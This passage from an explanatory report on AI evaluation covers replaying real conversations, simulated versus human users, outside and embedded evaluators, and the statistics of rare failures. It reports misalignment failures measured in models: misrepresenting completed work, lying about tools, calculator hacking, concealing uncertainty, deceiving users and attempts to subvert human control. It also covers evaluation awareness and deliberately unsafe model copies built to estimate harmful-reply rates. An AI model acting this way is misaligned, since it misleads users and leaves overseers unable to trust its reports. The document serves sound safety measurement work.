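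Comparing the simulation's failure rates with those in real use is a more useful check. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's own sessions with GPT-5.4 and reports that the rates of misbehaviour matched, just about within the margin of error. However, a model replaying its own sessions is likely to repeat many of its earlier steps, which makes the original record especially useful. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the record helps less when a new model takes a substantially different path. The forecast for employees' use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which later monitoring broadly confirmed, is better evidence because it involved a new model.

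The sample also leaves out some of the hardest cases. OpenAI could use only sessions for which it had the complete state of the code, and work that depends on other systems is harder to reconstruct. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a study by other researchers, examines what goes wrong when a simulator lacks such information. It compares simulated versions of 14 tools from the workplace application Lark with the real tools, using 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures. A simulator that had only the tools' documentation returned generic error messages, without the details an agent needs to work out what to fix. Another, built with data on how the tools behaved, reproduced their specific error codes, and its answers were about three times as similar to the real tools' answers.

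Some simulator errors change what the agent can do. *GlobeBench* (2026) describes cases in which a simulator invented a rule and blocked an action that the real system would have accepted. The agent may then give up or try something else, and the tester never learns what would have happened if the action had been accepted. *EnvSimBench* (2026) cites earlier research in which models predicted a program's behaviour less accurately as the number of linked changes grew. A simulator that handles one file edit well may therefore become less accurate during a long task.

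### Programs that play the user

Long jobs often involve several messages from the user. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, collected 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used agents in JetBrains programming tools. A third of the sessions had at least three user messages. In those sessions, people switched between kinds of request, such as asking how the code worked, planning a change and reviewing the result.

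A tester can't just send the recorded messages to a new agent. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that later messages have to respond to what the new agent has done. For example, "No, the other file" makes no sense if the agent has already chosen the right one. Many testers therefore have a language model play the user, which raises the question of whether agents perform the same way with simulated users as with people.

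*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) still described direct comparisons of human and simulated users as scarce. Two larger comparisons followed in 2026, both based on τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. In τ-bench, a model normally plays a customer with a goal, such as returning an order, and a program checks whether the agent made the right changes to a database. In both studies, researchers replaced the simulated customers with people.

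Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people for 165 airline and retail tasks and had three people attempt each task. They also tested 31 simulated users on the same tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models acting as users, up to 77.8% of the time.

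This may be because simulated customers write differently from people. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3%. Simulated customers also tended to give their details at once, while a person might just ask for help with a return. *UserProxyBench* (2026) gives an example in which a simulated customer supplies a phone number before the agent asks for it. The agent then gets credit for the task without having to gather the information, even though the test was partly designed to check whether it could.

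Simulated users can be harder to deal with without being more realistic. Naous and colleagues trained models on real conversations to play users, and assistants did substantially worse with them, which the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) attributes to greater realism. Zhou and colleagues also found lower success rates with four models trained to imitate users or human conversation, but they attribute this to the trouble these models had following complicated instructions. An agent can fail because the simulated customer is realistically vague or because the simulator omits a request it was instructed to make.

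*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used fewer tasks but a more varied group of people. The researchers recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups, and gave each person four of 18 retail tasks to complete with GPT-4o as the agent. They had measured each task's difficulty by how many times the agent succeeded in five attempts with a simulated user, and had chosen three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. This selection fixed the average success rate with simulated users at 50%. With American participants, the rate was 45.2%.

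That difference is small because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with a simulated user, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated attempts. Chance probably explains part of the first gap. An agent with a true success rate of 31% on a task will fail five times in a row about 16% of the time, so the tasks it always failed will include some of these.

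The differences between groups are much less likely to be due to chance. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI, so a single simulated customer can't represent both groups. The same agent's success rate on all 115 retail tasks also ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model played the customer. A buyer comparing agents tested with different simulated users could mistake this for a difference between the agents.

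Participants in both studies had assigned goals. Someone paid by researchers to return an order has little reason to lose interest halfway through. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, instead studied people deciding whether to spend their own money, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. At several points in a conversation, Chen gave a model the transcript so far and had it write the customer's next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages.

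The simulated messages closely matched those of eventual buyers, but not those of non-buyers. Non-buyers resisted the sale in 25.1% of their real messages and 13.5% of the simulated ones, and were considering a purchase in 21.9% of the real messages and 40.1% of the simulated ones. Prompting the simulator to allow impatience or lack of interest reduced the average error, but mostly by making buyers too reluctant, and the difference between the two groups barely changed.

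After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers considered buying, compared with 45% of real ones, so a developer choosing how forceful an agent should be would see pressure work better in simulation than it does with real customers. The study covers one service and relies on a model to label the messages, although the main result held when Chen used a different model. It also compares only messages that customers sent, so it doesn't measure whether a simulated customer would stop replying when a real one does.

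Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers each subject and a range of difficulty. The tester can then report whether the agents rank in the same order with simulated users as with people. The researchers warn that their results may not extend to coding, where users and tasks are quite different.

### Turning a session into a task

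Wu and colleagues base their simulated user on a real coding session, which gives it more information than a short description of a customer would. They list the original user's requests and the circumstances that prompted each one. After each turn, the simulator either stays silent or sends the message that fits what the agent being tested has done. A model then scores the final code against a fixed list of requirements, and the researchers separately count how often the agent needed correcting. More capable agents generally succeeded more often and needed fewer corrections. The difference in corrections would not show up in a benchmark that provides all the instructions at the start.

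*SWE-Together* draws on public collections of coding sessions, which contain the tool use that public chat collections mostly lack. But of 11,260 sessions, only 109 became tasks, or about 1%. *TerminalWorld* kept a little under 2% of its recordings, and Chu and colleagues report how many remained at each stage:

| Stage | Recordings or tasks left |
|---|---|
| Public recordings of command-line work | 80,870 |
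| After removing private, destructive, very short, unclear or hard-to-repeat recordings | 9,492 |
| After rebuilding an environment in which the solution runs | 5,035 |
| After building tests that accept the solution and reject incomplete ones | 1,530 |

Chu and colleagues excluded work that used Windows, proprietary software or websites that were no longer available. Wu and colleagues rejected sessions whose main result depended on private credentials or a live service, including software deployments. The remaining tasks are ones that a tester can repeat safely, so they underrepresent work in which an agent could damage something outside the test.

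Selection can also favour tasks that an earlier agent could do. Jha and colleagues built a benchmark called Harvest from requests to a coding assistant at Meta, but included only those that led to code that programmers approved and added to the shared codebase. This excluded any request where the assistant's work was so poor that the programmer abandoned it. Even so, five newer models had success rates of only 42.9% to 58.2%. Harvest could help the company choose between these models, but it can't show whether a new model solves the problems that the old assistant couldn't.

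Harvest preserves each programmer's exact words, but it leaves out requests that automated tests can't judge, such as requests to explain code, and, in this version, all conversations with more than one user message. Chu and colleagues instead had a model infer what the person in each recording was trying to achieve and write a clear instruction, including where to save the result. Three of the researchers checked 150 tasks and, by majority vote, judged 90.7% faithful to the recording. Even an instruction that preserves someone's aim can be much clearer than anything a hurried user would type.

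Even the boundaries of a task can be unclear. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* that one piece of work may extend over several sessions, while an unrelated conversation may occur alongside the same code change. They built a public set of 242 tasks using software that groups related sessions and discards the rest. Slinko and colleagues instead split 700 existing benchmark tasks into steps to make them more like real sessions. This roughly doubled the cost of running the agent without consistently changing its success rate, so a developer that tests only with complete instructions could greatly underestimate the cost of long sessions.

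Benchmarks built from recorded work include things that experts leave out. Of the 1,280 commands in the *TerminalWorld* solutions, 91% don't appear in Terminal-Bench, a well-known set of command-line tasks written by experts. On 200 tasks that Chu and colleagues had checked by hand, the best of eight models succeeded 62.5% of the time. GPT-5.5 scored 53.5%, compared with nearly 83% on Terminal-Bench.

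Chu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.20 between the models' scores on the two benchmarks and concluded that expert-written tests transfer poorly to real work. With only eight models, however, the true correlation could be between about −0.6 and 0.8 by a standard calculation. The researchers also chose the 200 tasks partly for their length and specialised tools, so the scores don't represent ordinary command-line use. To find out which benchmark better predicts an agent's usefulness, someone would have to compare both sets of scores with how well the same agents perform for their users.

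## Can outside evaluators test on real use without the developer's logs?

Developers hold most of the records of how well a system serves its users, including the conversations that OpenAI replays in deployment simulation. Because these conversations are private, a developer usually can't share them with a university, a government institute or a rival company. The developer therefore controls the best evidence about its own model. It decides which conversations to sample, which failures to count and which results to publish, and outsiders can't reproduce its forecasts to check them.

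Outside evaluators can replay public conversations or persuade the developer to give them access. OpenAI's researchers have measured how much accuracy a forecast loses when it uses public conversations. In autumn 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to host outside evaluators.

### WildChat

WildChat, which supplied some of the climate questions in Liu and colleagues' audit, is a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Hugging Face Spaces, where people publish AI applications for others to try. In return, users explicitly agreed to let the creators collect their conversations and release them without identifying details.

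Sheahan and Carroll (2026) acknowledge in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that there were good reasons to expect WildChat to be a poor substitute for a developer's own logs. People who had agreed to publication may have avoided sensitive subjects. The conversations are two to three years older than the use the researchers wanted to predict. They are also short. In the researchers' sample, about 67% had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. The conversations include little tool use and little of the long-running work that people now give to agents. WildChat's users, who found a free chatbot on a site for AI developers, were probably also more technical than the average ChatGPT user.

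Other researchers have built benchmarks by selecting difficult prompts from WildChat, but deployment simulation needs a random sample. In longer conversations, the candidate model also has to continue from earlier replies written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

### How accurate are forecasts from public conversations?

Williams and colleagues drew 100,000 random WildChat conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. They compared the failure rates in these replies with those in real ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations.

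If a forecast is 50 failures per 100,000 replies, an error by a factor of 2.44 means that the true rate is either about 20 or about 122. That is accurate enough to distinguish a common failure from a rare one, but an evaluator couldn't be confident that a model would stay under a limit of, say, 60. Forecasts from WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better only 63.9% of the time, although this is significantly better than guessing.

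Sheahan and Carroll added two older models, o3 and GPT-5, and examined 19 kinds of failure. Forecast and observed rates correlated at 0.65. As with OpenAI's private data, part of this correlation arises because some failures are consistently more common than others. To remove this effect, they ranked the models separately for each failure, once by the WildChat forecasts and once by the observed rates. The rank correlation averaged 0.57 over 18 failures, which is good evidence that testing on WildChat reveals real differences between models.

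It also brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to real use. People had written these prompts at least a year before the model existed, so an outsider could have found a new fault by replaying old conversations.

The sample size limits which failures an outside evaluator can find. If a failure occurs in 3 of every 100,000 replies, the chance of missing it in a sample of 100,000 is (1 − 0.00003)^100,000, or about 5%. With the same sample size, the evaluator would miss a failure ten times rarer about three times in four.

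An outsider would probably do worse than OpenAI did. Sheahan and Carroll ran the models with the same safety systems that ChatGPT uses, and they had OpenAI's existing graders. Outsiders usually reach a model through an API, and Wang and colleagues found that answers from the API can differ from the chatbot's. Outsiders also need access to the candidate model before release, which only the developer can give.

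Anyone can repeat a test on public conversations, but a developer can also train its model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators need privacy too, partly to protect test sets that developers haven't seen. An evaluator could keep a fresh set of conversations secret, but then other researchers couldn't check the results.

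### Agents and hidden reasoning

WildChat was least useful for predicting the failures most connected with agents. Sheahan and Carroll put six of their 19 failures in this group:

- misrepresenting completed work
- promising to work in the background
- fabricating facts
- lying about tools
- calculator hacking
- concealing uncertainty

The multiplicative errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other 13. Yet the researchers report an average error of only 3.6 for all eight misalignment failures, which include these six. The two figures can't both be based on ordinary averages. A multiplicative error is never below 1, so an ordinary average would be at least 37 for the six and at least 28 for all eight. The 3.6 must come from a method that gives less weight to very large errors, such as averaging their logarithms, and a few enormous errors may account for much of the 37-fold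 difference.

The observed rates came from ChatGPT, where agents do much less of the work than in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Forecasts for a coding agent could be even worse.

Outside evaluators face a further difficulty because they generally can't see the reasoning that a model writes before it replies. Graders use this reasoning to judge, for example, whether a model that sounded certain had privately expressed doubts. OpenAI's researchers therefore repeated the grading with the reasoning hidden. The published figures differ because the paper covers three models and the blog post covers five:

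| Average multiplicative error, misalignment failures | Reasoning visible | Reasoning hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4) | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Sheahan and Carroll (the same three, o3 and GPT-5) | 3.6 | 4.0 |

The average loss is small, and in the three-model comparison it could be due to chance. But for concealed uncertainty, the error was about three times as large when the reasoning was hidden. One would expect this, because concealing uncertainty means thinking one thing and writing another, whereas a fabricated quotation is visible in the reply.

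Hidden reasoning also makes it harder to detect evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, describes monitoring a model's reasoning as a primary way to detect this awareness, but evaluators can read the reasoning only if the developer gives them access. A candidate model may also recognise a WildChat conversation as a test more easily than a recent conversation, because a 2023 chatbot wrote the earlier replies.

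### Comparing models from different companies

Public conversations let researchers compare models from different companies, which no developer can do with its own logs. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies, including OpenAI, and had GPT-5.4 Thinking grade the replies. Companies differ on what content is acceptable, so the researchers gave the grader no list of failures and asked only whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned.

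Sheahan and Carroll compared the resulting order with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user or undermining human oversight. Jan Leike had published the Petri results as a chart, and they inferred the names of any unlabelled models from their release dates. Eleven models appeared in both sets of results, and both methods gave the same order for 53 of the 55 possible pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.973.

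Such close agreement is surprising because one method uses ordinary, often trivial requests and the other uses constructed tests of rare dangers. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that a model's general safety may affect both results, so its behaviour in everyday conversations would give some indication of how it behaves when the stakes are high. Their more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall score may depend largely on common failures, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, that also appear in WildChat. The agreement would then be weak evidence about rare and serious misbehaviour. They don't know which explanation is right.

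A third possibility is that newer models do better on both tests. Sheahan and Carroll found similar trends over time with the two methods, and any two scores that improve with each generation will rank old and new models in a similar order. Comparing models released at about the same time would reduce this effect. Comparing the WildChat ranking with Petri's scores for serious misbehaviour alone would help decide between the researchers' own explanations.

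The researchers also warn that an OpenAI model was grading OpenAI's products. The grader wasn't told where a reply came from, but it might still give higher scores to replies that follow OpenAI's policies. Using o3 as the grader reversed only five of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this hardly answers the concern. The agreement with Petri, Anthropic's tool, is more reassuring, because a grader that strongly favoured OpenAI's models should have produced a ranking that differed more from Petri's. Repeating the experiment with graders from several companies would be a better check.

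### What consent does to a sample

Evaluators are right to ask people's permission to use their conversations, but those who agree may use the system differently from those who refuse. Suppose users of the invented assistant from the start of this report share 20% of their summarising and coding conversations but only 5% of their medical ones. Medical questions would make up 5% of use but only 1.3% of the shared conversations. At the same failure rates as before, an evaluator would estimate an overall failure rate of 2.0% instead of 2.7%.

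Reweighting by the true share of each kind of use would correct this, but it would not correct for differences between what people share and what they withhold within a kind of use. If people share their questions about colds and withhold those about addiction, the evaluator can give medical questions the right weight and still get the wrong failure rate for them.

OpenAI's private sample has the same weakness, since it includes only people who let the company use their data to improve its models. Comparing WildChat with that sample can't show how the model behaves with people who refused to share their data with either WildChat or OpenAI.

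Removing names doesn't fully protect privacy. Williams and colleagues say that OpenAI automatically removed account identifiers and identifiable information before using the conversations, and they published only overall rates. A public collection needs stronger protection because anyone can search it. A message that mentions a village, a rare illness and a job may identify its writer without giving a name. The user may also have pasted in an email from someone who never agreed to share it. If the collectors discover such a message after publication, they can delete their own copy but can't delete the copies other people have downloaded.

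Strictly removing details can also spoil the test. A request to write a letter to a landlord is still a fair test of writing if the address is left blank, but a request to find errors in a medical record isn't a fair test if the software has removed the dates.

### Newer conversations and summaries of use

Newer public conversations would help most with agents. Public coding sessions, such as those behind *SWE-Together*, shouldn't be used to estimate failure rates until someone has compared the forecasts with real use, as OpenAI did for ordinary chat. Sheahan and Carroll want developers to make this comparison for public collections gathered with users' consent, so that outsiders know how far to trust the collections without any private conversations being exposed. Williams and colleagues also want other companies to check WildChat against their own data, because its conversations come from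 ChatGPT and may work better for OpenAI's models than for others.

Users could also donate past conversations. These could include recent work with several companies' products, and an evaluator could ask donors about their age, job and habits to see who was missing. But donors can leave out whatever embarrasses them, and someone angry about a wrong answer may be especially keen to donate it, which would make the failure rate look too high. An evaluator could reduce this bias by asking each donor for a random selection of conversations, or by asking people to agree to donate before the conversations take place.

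A developer can also publish information about use without publishing conversations. Anthropic's Clio system uses a language model to summarise conversations and group similar ones, so that analysts can study patterns of use without reading individual chats. An outsider can learn from these summaries how common each use is, but they contain no prompts to replay.

An evaluator can combine the two sources by measuring the failure rate for each kind of request in WildChat and weighting it by that kind's published share of current use. This would correct for changes in the mix of requests since 2024, but not for requests missing from WildChat. The evaluator would also still have to trust the developer's categories and figures.

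### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make the results of such access useful. For testing on real use, the answer depends largely on whether evaluators can examine what happens in users' conversations, or at least count the failures in them.

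Anthropic announced the start of its programme on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six people from METR received company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question.

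But the same report says that customer data remain off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says instead that Anthropic can remove customer data from METR's reports, which leaves open whether METR may read the data. If it can't, its staff may know a lot about how Anthropic tests its models but still be unable to check those tests against what users ask.

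OpenAI followed on 16 November, reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's description of what they may see, which includes model versions saved during training, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems. It doesn't mention customers' conversations. The description may be incomplete, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that the initial assessments focus on models during training and internal use.

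Real use includes use by the developer's own staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model shortly before release come too late to catch some of the worst risks, because the developer may already have been using the model internally for a long time. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and they will examine, among other questions, whether models have tried to subvert human control while working for OpenAI's staff. However, employees don't use a model as the public does, so records of their use can't show how often it will give a customer bad medical advice.

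Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's own tests more directly. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, beginning in early December, of how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture behaviour such as deception. Transluce's staff will see models' raw reasoning, which would remove one of the limitations of the WildChat experiment. They will also read many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. Transluce says this access is not "employee-like". OpenAI can decline requests for more, though Transluce will report which requests it refused. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

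Critics say the arrangements are much narrower than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the organisations seem free to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, a main contributor to OpenAI's deployment simulation work, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" after the company fired him. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

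The developers also choose their evaluators, so an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid conflict. The right to publish unfavourable findings helps, as does Transluce's decision to take no payment for its pilot, but neither gives an evaluator access to evidence the developer withholds.

An evaluator could test on real use without reading anyone's conversations. It could write the grading instructions, specify a random sample, and have the developer run the graders on its own systems and return only the number of failures of each kind. Staff working inside the company could check that the developer used the whole sample and the right model. A report of one failure in an unusual category might still point to a particular person, so small counts would need care. Users would also need to know that the company runs outsiders' graders on their conversations, even if no outsider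 reads them.

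## Which failures does a sample of ordinary use miss?

An evaluator who read every conversation with the previous model would still miss some of the most important failures. Some are so rare that no practical sample is likely to include one. Others happen only when someone tries to cause them, depend on an ability that people rarely ask the model to use, or arise in tasks that nobody gave the old model because it couldn't do them. These gaps are the best argument for constructed tests. A bigger sample helps a good deal with rare failures but much less with the others.

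### Rare and severe failures

The formula for the expected failure rate leaves out severity unless the tester multiplies each term by the harm one such failure does. Suppose a model gives a clumsy answer once in 1,000 conversations, doing one unit of harm, and contributes to a disaster once in 10 million, doing a million units. On average, clumsy answers do 0.001 units of harm per conversation and disasters do 0.1, a hundred times as much. A test in which no disaster occurs therefore misses nearly all the expected harm.

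The hypothetical clinic needed 299 dosage questions without a wrong dose to be 95% confident of a rate below 1 in 100. The same calculation gives a simple rule for any test of n independent trials without a failure:

**95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n**

The 3 comes from setting the chance of such a run to 5%, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting no deaths in their series of keyhole operations.

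The same arithmetic shows how quickly the necessary sample grows. The last column of this table assumes a service with ten million conversations a day:

| Failure rate | Chance of at least one in a sample of 1 million | Sample needed for a 95% chance of at least one | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | over 99.9% | 300,000 | 100 a day |
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | 3 million | 10 a day |
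| 1 in 10 million | 10% | 30 million | 1 a day |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 300 million | 1 every ten days |

Williams and colleagues illustrate the limits of deployment simulation with a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of 30 million conversations, about 23 times as large as all the data in their study, would probably contain only a few examples of it.

Measuring a failure rate takes many more trials than seeing one failure. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that a tester needs about 10 million trials to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate. That many trials would produce about 100 failures, give or take ten.

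The rule also assumes that the tester recognises every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who combine the results of medical studies, advises them that when a study reports no harm, they should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If a grader notices only half the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. False alarms matter more as failures get rarer. A grader that raises one false alarm per 10,000 replies would raise about 3,000 false alarms in a sample of 30 million, and somebody would have to find the three or so real failures among them.

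Finally, the trials have to be independent. If a tester collects 100 replies to each of 30 prompts and none of the 3,000 replies fails, the tester can still say little about other prompts. With those reservations, a larger sample of use helps with rare failures, and the main obstacle is its cost.

### How rare a new kind of failure can an audit find?

A grader can check every reply for a failure the developer has already listed. Unlisted failures are harder to find because nobody has described them in advance. Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new kind of failure would have to be for their audit of about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 to find it.

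The researchers assumed that the audit catches every new kind of failure that appears at least ten times in the sample. A failure that occurs in about one in 35,000 replies (0.00286%) would appear 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times in only 0.5% of samples. The researchers allowed for up to ten new kinds of failure, so the chance of missing any that is at least this common is at most ten times 0.5%, or 5%.

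The resulting threshold, about 0.003%, is more than six times as high as the 3/n bound for a listed failure in the same sample. In a service with ten million replies a day, a failure just below the threshold could happen more than 280 times a day. Some failures that OpenAI already tracks are rarer than the threshold. The graders found extremist content in 0.8 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2. A new kind of failure at that rate would have appeared about six times in 700,000 replies, too few for the researchers' assumption to cover.

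The threshold is only as reliable as this assumption, which rests on one past success. If the audit needed 30 examples to detect a pattern, the threshold would rise to about 0.0066%. If it couldn't detect a kind of failure at all, such as a slight bias that shows only when someone compares thousands of replies, no sample would be large enough. Sampling ten times as many conversations would lower the threshold roughly tenfold, but the audit would have to detect ten examples among seven million.

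### Sampling where failures are likely

Testers can do better than a uniform sample if they know roughly where failures occur. In stratified sampling, they divide use into groups, called strata, and draw more heavily from those where they expect failures. They then weight each failure to correct for the uneven sampling, as in the earlier example of the assistant's medical questions.

Suppose that failures occur in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and 90% of them fall in 1% of traffic. A uniform sample of 100,000 contains one failure on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none. The tester could instead draw half the sample from the risky 1%:

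| | Risky 1% of traffic | Other 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per 100,000 conversations | 90 | 0.1 |
| Conversations in the stratified sample | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Expected failures in the sample | 45 | 0.05 |
| Weight of each failure | 0.02 | 1.98 |

The weight is the group's share of traffic divided by its share of the sample, so for the risky group it is 1% ÷ 50%, or 0.02. The 45 failures count as 45 × 0.02 = 0.9 per 100,000 conversations, close to the true rate of 1. The tester also has 45 failures to study instead of one.

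The tester learns a lot about the failures they suspected but almost nothing about the remaining tenth, which the sample will usually still miss. About 95% of such samples contain no failure from the other 99% of traffic, so the estimate is a little low. In the other 5%, a single failure with a weight of 1.98 raises the estimate to about 2.9.

How much this method saves depends on how concentrated failures are, and Kim and colleagues found highly concentrated failures in some school arithmetic problems. They generated about 100,000 versions of each problem by changing its names and numbers. In a problem about juggling balls, about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, came from versions in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. The model repeatedly made mistakes when multiplying by 2/7.

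The researchers found the numbers that caused failures by testing random versions of a problem, noting the values in those that failed, and drawing the next versions more often from these values. They repeated this process, then reweighted the results to recover the failure rate for the original mix. For the most favourable combination of model and problem, uniform sampling would have needed 156 times as many runs for the same precision. The method also revealed differences that are hard to see in an ordinary score. On one problem, two models were both more than 99.9% accurate, but one failed 2.4 times as often as the other.

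Real conversations don't come with a list of replaceable parts, so their failures may be harder to find. The search also needs a few initial failures to guide it. Kim and colleagues left out model-problem combinations for which they saw too few failures. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling for future deployment simulations, but they haven't tried it. A developer that tries it will need some idea of which conversations are risky, and constructed tests are one of the best ways to get that.

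### Many replies to one prompt

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request once may agree to it on the thousandth attempt. A test that collects one reply to each prompt can easily miss this.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) borrows a technique from electronics, where engineers heat or vibrate a component to expose its faults sooner. Broadwater sent the same prompts to several models many times, varying how random the replies were, and treated each reply as an independent trial. Models that scored similarly on about 90 safety prompts, with three attempts at each, could have quite different failure rates when sampled more heavily. Broadwater warns that replies may not be fully independent, for example if a temporary fault in the service affects many at once,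 which would make the true uncertainty larger than calculated.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the models' training. They compared the results with a single reply in which the model always chose its most likely next word:

| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
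|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged which replies were harmful, and with so many replies, even a very accurate judge can distort the result. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, a safe model would appear to fail on 63% of the requests. Olmo's figure of 17.9% suggests that false flags were rarer than that, at least for its replies. All five models are small, so the percentages may not apply to the models behind popular chatbots.

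Because 10,000 replies per request are expensive, Angell and colleagues developed a shortcut using importance sampling. They make a deliberately unsafe copy of the model by shifting its internal activity in a direction that separates examples of unsafe behaviour from safe ones. They sample replies from this copy and weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it:

**estimated rate = total weight of the harmful replies ÷ number of replies sampled**

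**weight of a reply = its probability under the original model ÷ its probability under the unsafe copy**

Suppose half the copy's replies are harmful, and each of these is 5,000 times less likely under the original. The original's estimated rate of harmful replies is then 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The researchers could estimate rates of about this size with 500 samples, and overall they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary counting would.

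They then had a model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more persuasive. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful replies rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. That was the worst of 25, so a typical rewording has a smaller effect. Even so, the rate for one wording is poor evidence of the rate for other wordings of the same request.

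The shortcut requires access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), which outsiders don't have for most leading models. It also requires the unsafe copy to fail in the same ways as the original. If the original sometimes gives a kind of harmful reply that the copy almost never gives, the estimate will usually be too low, and when the copy does give such a reply, it will count extremely heavily in the estimate.

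Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, describe this as the central difficulty in designing the altered model. They note that the method of Angell and colleagues needs examples of the failure, which may be hard to get. They instead train a copy of the model to produce the failure more often, and hold back the training when a few replies start to dominate the weights. In tests on two small models, they estimated the rates of events as rare as one in a billion. For some events rarer than one in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with the training counted.

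These were artificial events, such as the appearance of particular tokens, whose true rates the researchers could establish independently. The method also needs a training signal that measures whether a reply is getting closer to the failure, which is easy to define for a word but harder for "deleted important data". Each estimate covers only one prompt, so a developer would need to repeat the work over a sample of real prompts to estimate how often the failure occurs in use.

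### Forecasting from the worst prompts in a small test

A model may behave well on all 1,000 prompts in a test and still fail when users send a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from how close the test prompts came to causing one. For each prompt, they estimate the probability that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability. A prompt that fails once in 1,000 attempts will usually pass an ordinary test, but it is more worrying than one that fails once in a billion.

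The researchers then look at how the highest elicitation probability rises with the number of prompts. They found that it often follows a regular pattern, in which each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by roughly the same factor. An invented example shows how to extend the pattern:

| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability | Its logarithm (base 10) |
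|---|---|---|
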